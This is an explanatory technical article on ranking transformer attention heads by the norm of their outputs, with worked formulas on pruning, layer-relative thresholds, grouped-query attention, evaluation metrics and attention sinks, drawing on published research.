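# Scoring attention heads by the norm of their output, and what pruning shows about redundant heads in transformers

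## What an attention head adds to a transformer, and how one is removed

A transformer is a neural network that processes text by moving information between positions in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Attention heads move the information, and every layer runs several of them in parallel. The 2017 model had eight heads in each attention layer. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 672 heads across all layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, and 1,920 in Qwen2.5-14B, from Alibaba.

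Researchers have known since 2019 that they can remove many attention heads from a trained transformer with little change in its test results. One way to estimate which heads matter, using little compute, is to measure the size of each head's output vector, on the assumption that a head with a tiny output has little effect. Whether that assumption holds depends on what the head computes, what happens to its output, and how the experimenter removes the head.

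### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before text enters a transformer, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the English–German model of Vaswani and colleagues). A lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which had 512 numbers in the base version of that model.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a typical language model, each layer has an attention part, where the heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. At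 any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Most of the models discussed here predict the next token, so a head at a given position can use information only from that position and earlier ones. The older pruning experiments instead used translation models and BERT, a Google model from 2018. Translation models have an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, and some heads carry information from the encoder to the decoder. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, and its heads can use text both before and after their position.

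### One head, step by step

A head first multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors (64 numbers each in the 2017 base model). The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values contain that information.

To compute the head's result at one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position the head may draw on. A large dot product means a good match. It divides each of these scores by the square root of the key length, $\sqrt{d_k}$, and puts them through the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights: positive numbers that sum to one. Finally the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. For all positions at once, with the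 queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad Z = AV$$

Each row of $A$ holds the weights for one position, and the same row of $Z$ holds the head's output there, which is the weighted average of the value vectors. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep them from becoming more extreme when keys have more dimensions. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from.

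Suppose an attention head gives three positions scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4), the head's output is roughly (1.03, 0.85). The third position has the smallest weight but still supplies over a third of the first number, because its value vector is long. Attention weights alone are therefore a rather poor guide to a head's output.

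Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. Even when a sentence contains nothing relevant to the head, its output will be small only if the values it averages are small or cancel one another.

### A layer as a sum over its heads

Vaswani and colleagues described the combination of heads as a concatenation. The model lays the $h$ head outputs end to end, which in their base model turns eight vectors of 64 numbers into one of 512, and multiplies the long vector by an output projection matrix $W_O$:

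$$Y = [\,Z_1 \;\; Z_2 \;\; \cdots \;\; Z_h\,]\,W_O$$

Written this way, the heads seem to disappear into a single mixture. But $W_O$ has one row for each number in the long vector, so one can cut it into $h$ horizontal blocks, the first block for the first head and so on. Take the smallest interesting case, two heads with two numbers each. At some position the first head puts out $(a, b)$ and the second $(c, d)$, and the four rows of $W_O$ are $w_1$ to $w_4$. The product is

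$$a\,w_1 + b\,w_2 + c\,w_3 + d\,w_4 = (a\,w_1 + b\,w_2) + (c\,w_3 + d\,w_4)$$

The first bracket involves only the first head and its own block of the matrix, and the second bracket only the second head. Nothing changes with more heads or longer vectors, so in general

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{h} Z_i\, W_O^{(i)}$$

Elhage and colleagues prefer this form for understanding a model. Engineers keep the concatenated form, which gives the same result, because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than many small ones. Each term $Z_i W_O^{(i)}$ is a projected head output, the vector that head $i$ adds to the residual stream, and it has the same dimension as the stream. This identity gives the phrase "the contribution of one head" a clear meaning.

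Sandoval-Segura and colleagues object to treating the terms of the sum as more independent than they are. The model adds up all the heads of a layer before the total reaches the residual stream, and $W_O$ can make two heads cancel, with one contributing a vector and the other its negative. They are right. The layer's output is still the sum of its heads' contributions, but the size of one contribution doesn't measure how much it affects the total. Additivity also doesn't extend past the layer, because the feed-forward network that follows is non-linear, as is the normalization that transformers apply to the stream (Elhage and colleagues leave out normalization to simplify their algebra). So although a head adds a well-defined vector to the stream, its effect on the model's prediction has to be found by experiment.

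### Four things that "removing a head" can mean

The sum makes the experiment easy to write down. Put a switch $\xi_i$ in front of each term, as Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did in their pruning experiments on translation models and BERT:

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \xi_i\, Z_i\, W_O^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

When every mask variable $\xi_i$ is 1, this is the ordinary layer. Setting one to 0 deletes that head's term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. Zeroing the head output has the same effect as zeroing the projected head output, since zero times a matrix is zero. Instead of zero, experimenters also substitute a head's average output or its output on some other text. The rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged, which is why a transformer can still function after losing a head.

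In one-head removal, the experimenter switches off a single head, measures the model's performance, then switches the head back on and moves to the next. A model with 1,024 heads needs 1,024 such runs. Each result shows what one head adds when all the others are present, so Michel and colleagues describe a head whose removal does little harm as "redundant given the rest of the model."

Joint removal switches off many heads at once, and its effect cannot be predicted by adding up the effects of removing each head alone. If two heads copy the same name into the residual stream and later layers need only one copy, removing either head does no harm, but removing both does. If the projected outputs of two heads exactly cancel, removing either one changes the layer's total, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,024 heads form more than half a million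 pairs alone. Researchers therefore rank the heads by some score and remove them in that order, so the result depends as much on the ranking as on the heads.

Permanent pruning deletes the head's matrices from the model. This makes the model smaller and can also make it faster. A mask does neither, because the computer still calculates the head's output before multiplying it by zero. Some researchers train the model further after pruning so the remaining heads can adapt. If the pruned model then performs well, this shows that it can learn to do without the head, but the original model may still have used it.

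Dynamic skipping chooses which heads to skip separately for each input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues score every head on the current text and zero the low scorers for that text only. If such an experiment zeroes a tenth of a model's heads on average without harm, that does not show that a fixed tenth can be safely deleted, because every head could in principle be idle on some inputs and indispensable on others.

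### Heads that share keys and values

A design change since 2019 affects what can be gained by removing a head. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and loads them again for each new token, which is a severe bottleneck. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share a single key head and a single value head. A layer with one group uses multi-query attention, an earlier and more drastic design, while a layer with as many groups as heads uses ordinary multi-head attention. On T5-XXL, a large Google text model, eight groups cut the time per example from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on seven tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1. Some version of the idea is now standard. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Sebastian Raschka counts 96 models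 that use this family of attention among the 138 in a gallery of language-model designs.

In a model with grouped-query attention, each query head still has its own attention weights and output, so the sum over heads and the mask work as before. But deleting one query head saves less, because the other heads in its group still need the shared keys and values. In an ordinary layer with keys and values of equal length, deleting a head removes four parameter blocks of the same size (query, key, value and its slice of $W_O$) and the head's stored keys and values. In a grouped layer, it removes only the query block and the slice of $W_O$, unless every query head in the group is deleted.

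Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 by averaging its original key and value heads into shared ones, then trained the converted model for a further 5% of its original training steps. Its success after that training therefore doesn't by itself show that the original heads duplicated one another. The eight-group version already performed reasonably before the extra training, whereas the multi-query version needed the training to be useful at all. This suggests that the original heads overlapped, but only to a limited extent.

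### How researchers measure the damage

"Little loss" means little loss on a particular test, and the tests used in pruning research differ considerably in what they can detect.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $t$ predicted tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of a uniform choice among 16 tokens. The number depends on the vocabulary and on the procedure. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the company behind a widely used model library, reports 19.44 for the large version of GPT-2 on a standard test set when the text comes in separate chunks, and 16.44 when the chunks overlap so that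 the model has more context. Comparisons before and after pruning therefore mean something only under identical settings. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so a removal that destroys a rarely needed skill may barely register.

The usual score for translation is BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between a machine translation and a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Vaswani and colleagues' transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, a considerable advance of more than two points over the best earlier systems. A change of a tenth of a point is small by comparison.

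Sandoval-Segura and colleagues rely mainly on multiple-choice tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced one of these, MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that scores 60% can drop only 35 points before it does no better than chance. The prompt, often with five solved examples in front, ends in "Answer:", and the prediction is whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Each question takes one pass through the network, with no text generated, and the prediction depends only on the order of the four probabilities at the last position, so removing heads can change those probabilities a lot without changing any answers.

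Removing heads is more likely to spoil an answer that the model generates over many tokens. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The model writes out a solution token by token, and the grader checks the final number. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Cobbe and colleagues found that solutions soon became unrecoverable once they went wrong, although newer models sometimes catch their own mistakes. As a rough illustration, if removing some heads spoiled one token in a hundred at random, about 99% of single-token answers would be unaffected, but only about 37% of solutions a hundred tokens long.

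## How a head is scored by the norm of its output

The output norm score is the average length of the vectors a head puts out. For each position in a text, the researcher computes the Euclidean norm of the head output, then averages these norms over all positions. Writing $Z_{i,t}$ for the output of head $i$ at position $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert Z_{i,t}\rVert_2, \qquad \lVert z\rVert_2 = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \cdots + z_{d_v}^2}$$

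where $d_v$ is the number of entries in a head output. The output (1.03, 0.85) from the earlier three-position example has a norm of about 1.3. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared this score with eleven others as a way of finding inactive heads, and one version of it ranked first for 8 of their 14 models.

The order matters because taking the norm at each position before averaging keeps opposite outputs from canceling. If a head outputs a vector at one position and its exact negative at the next, averaging the vectors first would give a score of zero, even though the head changes the residual stream at both positions. Averaging the norms instead gives the full length of the vector.

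A weakness of averaging is that it gives a low score to a head with a large output on only a few tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, a head that outputs a vector of length 10 at one position and zero elsewhere scores 0.1, while a head that outputs a vector of length 0.5 at every position scores 0.5. *NIRVANA* (2025), a method for pruning large language models, adds up squared norms instead, which would reverse the order of these heads, with totals of 100 and 25. Neither choice is obviously right, since the single large output could be the head's entire function or a quirk of one token.

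The researcher also has to decide which token positions to include in the average. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used the same average norm on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to look for heads that respond to story-like text. They left out the special token at the start of each text because it is an attention sink with unusually large activations. In a model that reads left to right, a head at the first position can attend only to that position, so its output there is the first value vector. This position hardly affects the average over an MMLU prompt with five solved examples, which runs to roughly 3,000 tokens, but it has a tenth of the weight in a ten-token text. The average should also exclude padding, the filler tokens that evaluation software adds to make all the texts in a batch the same length.

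### Using only the last position, or only the values

Some scores use less of this information. The table lists the norm-based scores that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, where $V_{i,t}$ is the value vector of head $i$ at position $t$.

| What the researcher measures | Formula | What the score assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Head output, all positions | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert Z_{i,t}\rVert_2$ | Every position counts equally |
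| Head output, last position | $\lVert Z_{i,N}\rVert_2$ | Only the position that produces the answer counts |
| Value vectors, all positions | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert V_{i,t}\rVert_2$ | Short values mean short outputs |
| Value vector, first token | $\lVert V_{i,1}\rVert_2$ | The head attends mostly to the first token |

The last-position score suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer depends on the probabilities at the last position. But that position gets much of its information from earlier ones. An early head might write useful information at the position of a name, and a later head might then copy it to the last position. The early head could score close to zero at the last position even though the answer depends on what it wrote. The score is also noisier because it uses a single vector.

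In practice, the last-position and all-position scores agree fairly well. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score selected about a tenth of the heads. Of the heads that either score selected, 58% were selected by both, so about 73% of the heads in each set were also in the other.

Value vectors are a less direct measure. *One Token Is Enough*, a paper on diffusion language models, uses the triangle inequality to bound the output. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out, a weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the weighted average of their lengths:

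$$\lVert Z_{i,t}\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sum_{j} A_{i,t,j}\,\lVert V_{i,j}\rVert_2$$

Here $A_{i,t,j}$ is the attention weight that head $i$ gives to position $j$ when computing its output at position $t$. If every value vector is short, the output must be short. A low average length doesn't guarantee a short output, because the head may put all its weight on a long value vector. With 99 value vectors of length 0.1 and one of length 10, the average is about 0.2, but a head that always attends to the long one has outputs of length 10. Long value vectors can also produce a short output, because vectors that point in different directions can cancel.

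Grouped-query attention adds another problem for scores based only on value vectors. Query heads in the same group share these vectors, so they all get the same score, even when some are idle and others are busy.

The other two basic scores that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested are the sink score and the average entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens. Both scores use attention weights alone, so neither accounts for the length of the vectors that the head averages.

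### Comparing heads in different layers

Raw norms are hard to compare across layers. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a value vector norm of 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B may be the largest of any head in the first layer and the smallest in the last. A single cutoff for the whole model would therefore mostly select heads from layers where norms are small, rather than heads whose norms are low for their layer.

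The norm of the residual stream also tends to grow with depth, because every layer adds to the stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. A head output of norm 1 is therefore a much smaller relative change near the end of the model than near the beginning, so two heads with the same raw score can change the stream by very different proportions.

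The layer-relative output norm divides each head's score by the average score in its layer. For a layer with $h$ heads,

$$r_i = \frac{s_i}{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} s_j}, \qquad \text{flag head } i \text{ as possibly inactive if } r_i < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. With $\tau = 0.1$, the rule flags heads whose average output is less than a tenth of the layer average. Michel and colleagues had already normalized by layer in 2019. Their scores came from gradients, and they used the Euclidean norm of all the scores in the layer instead of the mean.

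Consider a layer with three heads whose average norms are 4.0, 3.0 and 0.3. The layer average is 7.3 / 3, or about 2.43, which gives these scores:

| Head | Average norm | Layer-relative score | Below 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.64 | No |
| B | 3.0 | 1.23 | No |
| C | 0.3 | 0.12 | Yes |

No theory determines the threshold, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the scores on MMLU questions and picked thresholds that would select 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 30% of the heads. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, selecting 15% of the heads required a threshold of 0.457 on MMLU, 0.435 on PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and 0.473 on WinoGrande (a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to). These values are close enough that a threshold from one test should select a similar share of heads on another.

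The thresholds are also rather high. A head scoring just under 0.457 still has nearly half the average output of its layer, so "inactive" at that threshold means noticeably weaker than the other heads in the layer, but not nearly silent.

### What the layer average hides

The layer-relative scores in any layer average exactly 1, so a threshold below 1 always keeps at least one head, even in a layer that the model could do without. If heads A, B and C had norms of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.003, they would get the same scores as before, although the whole layer would add almost nothing to the stream.

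In some layers, all the attention heads seem to be removable with little loss of accuracy. In *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) ran 1,024 token sequences through LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer model from Meta. For each layer, they divided the total length of the attention outputs by the total length of the incoming residual-stream vectors. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, about 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22 and about 0.08 in the last layer. Using a separate score based on the query and key weights, they then removed all attention from up to 16 layers, or two fifths of all the heads. Average accuracy on seven tests stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. A layer-relative score would have kept at least one head, and probably most of the heads, in each of those layers.

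Dividing a head's output norm by the norm of the residual stream, instead of by the layer average, would show when a whole layer is weak. Csordás and colleagues measured this ratio for whole attention outputs in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it dropped sharply around the middle of the model and partly recovered in the last few layers. They also found that skipping a late layer could considerably affect the model's prediction of the next token, even though it had little effect on later tokens. So this scaling makes layers comparable, but it doesn't show that a small contribution is unimportant.

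One strong head can cause the opposite error. In a layer with norms of 20, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 6.5, so the three weaker heads each score 0.31. At a threshold of 0.45, the rule flags all three, although their norms are small only relative to the strong head's. Dividing by the median instead would avoid this.

The layer average hides much less in some models. Most transformers add the sum of the heads straight to the residual stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, describes a design that first normalizes the sum to a standard size. Shrinking every head in a layer by the same factor therefore changes almost nothing, and only the heads' relative sizes matter. This design complicates pruning, because removing one head also changes how much the normalization scales the others.

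### Before or after the output projection

So far the score has used the head output $Z_i$. One could just as well measure the projected head output:

$$s_i^{\text{proj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert Z_{i,t}\,W_O^{(i)}\rVert_2$$

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure before the projection. They wanted to keep $W_O$ out of the measurement because it can make heads cancel.

Heads can cancel each other's output, but this is a weak argument for measuring the norm before the projection. Two heads that add opposite vectors can both have large norms before the projection as well as after it, so measuring earlier hides the cancellation without correcting for it.

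The projected output better represents the head's contribution, because in most transformers it is the vector that enters the residual stream. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced norm-based analysis of attention, includes the output projection in its measurements, as does *NIRVANA*.

There is also a mathematical objection to measuring before the projection. Multiply a head's value matrix by any positive number $c$ and divide its slice of $W_O$ by the same number. Then

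$$(c\,Z_i)\left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,W_O^{(i)}\right) = Z_i\,W_O^{(i)}$$

and the model computes exactly what it did before. The head's score before projection, however, is now $c$ times as large. Head C in the worked example could go from 0.3 to 3.0 with $c = 10$. The layer average would rise to 3.33, the head's relative score would be 0.9, and the rule would no longer flag it, although no prediction of the model had changed. Dividing by the layer average cannot correct this when different heads have different values of $c$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, gives a more general version in which an invertible matrix takes the place of $c$, so one can stretch some directions of the head output and shrink others.

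*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how much this kind of arbitrariness can damage a pruned model. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of a text classifier without changing its predictions, then pruned 22 heads from each version according to the size of their gradients. The pruned sets differed in only four heads, but one version kept 94.84% accuracy on a two-way sentiment test while the other fell to 50.92%, roughly chance. Kim tested gradient scores, not output norms, but the algebra above applies directly to norms.

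How likely is this to distort the scores of a model that nobody has deliberately rescaled? Probably not very. The slice $W_O^{(i)}$ can only lengthen or shorten a head output within fixed limits, given by its smallest and largest singular values:

$$\sigma_{\min}\,\lVert Z_{i,t}\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert Z_{i,t}\,W_O^{(i)}\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\,\lVert Z_{i,t}\rVert_2$$

If the slices in a layer stretch vectors by similar amounts, the two measurements will rank the heads similarly. In eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. This imbalance is mild, but it was measured over whole blocks of weights, and single heads may differ more. Kim also notes that some compression tools rescale paired matrices on purpose, so the two rankings may be more likely to differ in a model processed with one of them.

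Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the choice on three models. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Both columns use layer-relative scores.

| Model | Norm before projection | Norm after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.97% | 9.88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.29% | 5.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.54% | 9.04% |
| Average | 8.60% | 8.29% |

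The earlier measurement did better on two models and the later one on the third. With only three models and a handful of thresholds for each, an average difference of 0.31 points is too small to show that either is better. The share of removable heads was similar under both scores, but the heads themselves may differ. For a trained model used without modification, the choice seems to matter little in practice, though the projected norm is safer because rescaling cannot change it.

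Measuring the norm of a head's output after projection needn't take much more computation than measuring it before. The squared norm of the projected output is $Z_{i,t}\,(W_O^{(i)} W_O^{(i)\top})\,Z_{i,t}^\top$, and the matrix $W_O^{(i)} W_O^{(i)\top}$ is the same for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head output has 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096, so a researcher can compute one 128-by-128 matrix per head in advance and avoid computing the 4,096-number projected outputs.

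### The procedure and its cost

The layer-relative score takes a few lines. This version measures before the projection:

```
run the model on a text; in each attention layer:
    for each head i:
        Z[i] = A[i] @ V[i]                    # one row per position
        s[i] = mean(norm(row) for row in Z[i])
    layer_mean = mean(s)
    for each head i:
        r[i] = s[i] / layer_mean
        flagged[i] = (r[i] < threshold)
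```

Averaging $r_i$ over the texts in a calibration set gives one fixed ranking of the heads. For dynamic skipping, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zero the flagged heads before the next layer runs, so the scores in later layers reflect the removals in earlier ones.

Scoring the heads this way takes one forward pass per text. The model computes the head outputs anyway, and taking their norms adds very little work. Removing one head at a time needs a separate run for every head. The gradient scores of Michel and colleagues need only one run per example, but that run includes a backward pass and needs a correct answer to compute the loss. The output norm needs no gradients or labels. Nvidia's compression recipe in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) also estimates the importance of heads from activations, using only forward passes on a small calibration set.

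The model has to compute a head's output before a researcher can score it, so the score doesn't save any computation on that text. A saving is possible only if the result carries over to other texts, or if a measurement that takes less computation can predict it.

Text length also affects the result. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tracked the share of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct that fell below a fixed threshold of 0.457 as three texts grew to about 500 tokens. The share fluctuated while the texts were short and became steadier as they got longer. A calibration set of short snippets would therefore give less reliable scores than one of longer passages.

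### From a small norm to a removable head

A small norm is a fact about one vector inside the model. Calling the head removable is a prediction about what the model will do without it. The argument from one to the other needs several premises:

- The layer sums its heads, so removing one changes the layer's output by exactly that head's projected output. This follows from the algebra in most transformers. In OLMo 2 it holds only up to the normalization step that comes after the sum.
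- The output projection does not turn a short head output into a long contribution. Anyone who measures after the projection can drop this premise.
- Later layers do not amplify the small vector. A short vector could still point in a direction to which a later layer is very sensitive, or tip the balance between two answers with nearly equal probabilities. Nothing in the definition of the score excludes this.
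- Small changes stay small when many heads go at once. If a hundred heads in a layer each contribute a vector of length 0.1, their sum has length 1 when the vectors are at right angles to one another and length 10 when they all point the same way.
- The calibration inputs represent how people will use the model. A head can have a tiny output on English prose and a large one on computer code, and a score computed on prose alone would give no warning of that.

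## Why a head can attend strongly and output almost nothing

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not how much it adds to the residual stream. In many language models, a large share of the heads give most of their weight to the first token and often output very little.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues separated the two by writing a head's projected output at position $i$ as a sum over the positions it attends to:

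$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x\,W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the projected value vector, computed from the vector $x_j$ at position $j$ with a learned offset $b_V$. An attention weight is never negative, so it comes straight out of the norm:

$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k \alpha^2 f_k(x)^2} = \alpha\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

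A head multiplies each token's vector by its attention weight, so a token with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, the same length as a token with weight 0.09 and a vector of length 1 contributes.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT-base, which has 144 heads, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia, each containing two consecutive paragraphs with a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that these separators get very large weights, although changing the weights didn't affect BERT's predictions. They suspected that attending to the separator was a "no-op", a way for a head to add nothing when the text held nothing relevant to it.

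The norms supported this reading. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was -0.69, so large weights mostly went with short vectors. The correlation was -0.34 for the token that opens each sequence, -0.25 for commas and periods, and only -0.06 for all other tokens. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights were no smaller.

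The weighted norms also did better than attention weights alone on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German–English translation model to match each word with its counterpart in the other language. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with weighted norms and 29.8% with attention weights.

### How an attention sink works

In language models that read left to right, the first token usually has the same role as BERT's separator. For example, a head might be able to attend to 100 tokens, none of them relevant. Its weights must still sum to one. If all the scores are equal, each token gets 0.01 and the head adds an average over all 100 tokens to the stream. If the first token's score is 8 points higher than the others, it gets about 97% of the weight and the other 99 tokens share the remaining 3%. If the first token's value vector then has length 0.05 and the others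 have length 1, the output can be no longer than about $0.97 \times 0.05 + 0.03 \times 1$, or 0.08.

So a head needs both a high score for the first token and a short value vector for that token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are both much shorter than those of other tokens, but its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes the dot product large. The short value vector is more surprising, because the first token's residual-stream vector is far longer than the others in most layers. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) attributes the short value vector to the direction of the residual-stream vector, because the value matrix maps vectors in that direction to almost zero.

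The first token is a convenient sink because it is the only one that every position can attend to. It doesn't have to be a special start marker. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) note in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that an earlier OLMo model, which has no such marker, still uses whatever token comes first as the sink.

Guo and colleagues also propose an explanation of how sinks develop during training. If a head's output makes predictions worse on most text, training shifts the head's attention toward tokens with short value vectors, which reduces the harm. As these tokens receive more attention, their value vectors affect the output more, so training shrinks those vectors too. In one late layer of OLMo, the researchers observed that the sinks' share of attention rose early in training and that their value vectors became much shorter than those of other tokens.

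Strong sinks are common. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1, 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8B model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, as did 73% of heads in the 70B model and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405B model. These percentages describe where heads attend and don't show how many have small outputs.

### Heads that are idle only on some text

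Guo and colleagues call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. They developed the idea on a toy task in which each character usually depends only on the one before it, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare, but after any of three trigger characters, the next character copies the one before the trigger. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on this task. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. When they zeroed the attention output, the model did worse than random guessing on the copying but predicted the ordinary characters as well as before.

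Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text, but spreads its attention over other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Zeroing the head raised the model's prediction error considerably on code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its condition for becoming active was easy to interpret, so it doesn't show how common such a clear division is, but it does show that a head can be inactive on one kind of text and active on another.

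The switch can also happen from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues studied a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest. Averaging over positions would therefore give such a head a low score on ordinary prose, where apostrophes are rare.

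### Cases that complicate the picture

Some heads divide their attention between two sinks. In OLMo, both the first token and the period act as sinks on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." By the end of training, the two together received over 90% of the attention in layer 24, and both had short value vectors. A head that gave each of them 0.47 would output almost nothing, but a sink score based on the first token alone would put it below one half. The output norm would identify this head without any adjustment for the second sink.

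A sink with a long value vector is harder to classify. The first position can attend only to itself, so its value vector doesn't depend on the text that follows. A head that always attends to the same start marker therefore adds nearly the same vector at every position, whatever the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports measurements that fit this, with the sink's weighted value vector highly consistent across tokens within each head. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a vector can dominate the head's output at many positions if it is long enough.

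That head has a large output norm, so the norm score would keep it, even though its output contains almost no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average would change very little, but replacing it with zero could do real damage by removing a constant that later layers may rely on. An engineer could in principle delete the head and add its constant to the layer as a bias. The constant may also be useful in itself. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), rotating head outputs toward the direction of the sink's value vector improved performance.

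A head could also have a small output without any sink, by spreading its attention over value vectors that cancel. The average of 100 vectors of length 1 has length 0.1 if they are all at right angles to one another. But this seems to happen less than one might expect. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the projected value vectors of ordinary tokens point somewhat the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2. With that much agreement, the average of 100 vectors of length 1 has a length of

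$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{99}{100}\times 0.2} \approx 0.46$$

So attention spread evenly over a text would typically leave nearly half the vector length, which makes a sink much more effective at producing a small output.

The sink's own value vector isn't just short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it points slightly against the others, with a cosine of about -0.2, and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also reports slightly negative cosines. The sink therefore cancels part of what the other tokens add. Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of the output as

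$$\lVert o\rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $v_1$ is its projected value vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other vectors and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with $v_1$. If the sink's vector has length 0.3, the others have length 1 and $\gamma$ is -0.06, the output is shortest at a sink weight of about 0.88, where its length is 0.27. At a weight of 1 it is 0.30. More attention to the sink, then, doesn't always mean a smaller output, though in this example the difference is slight.

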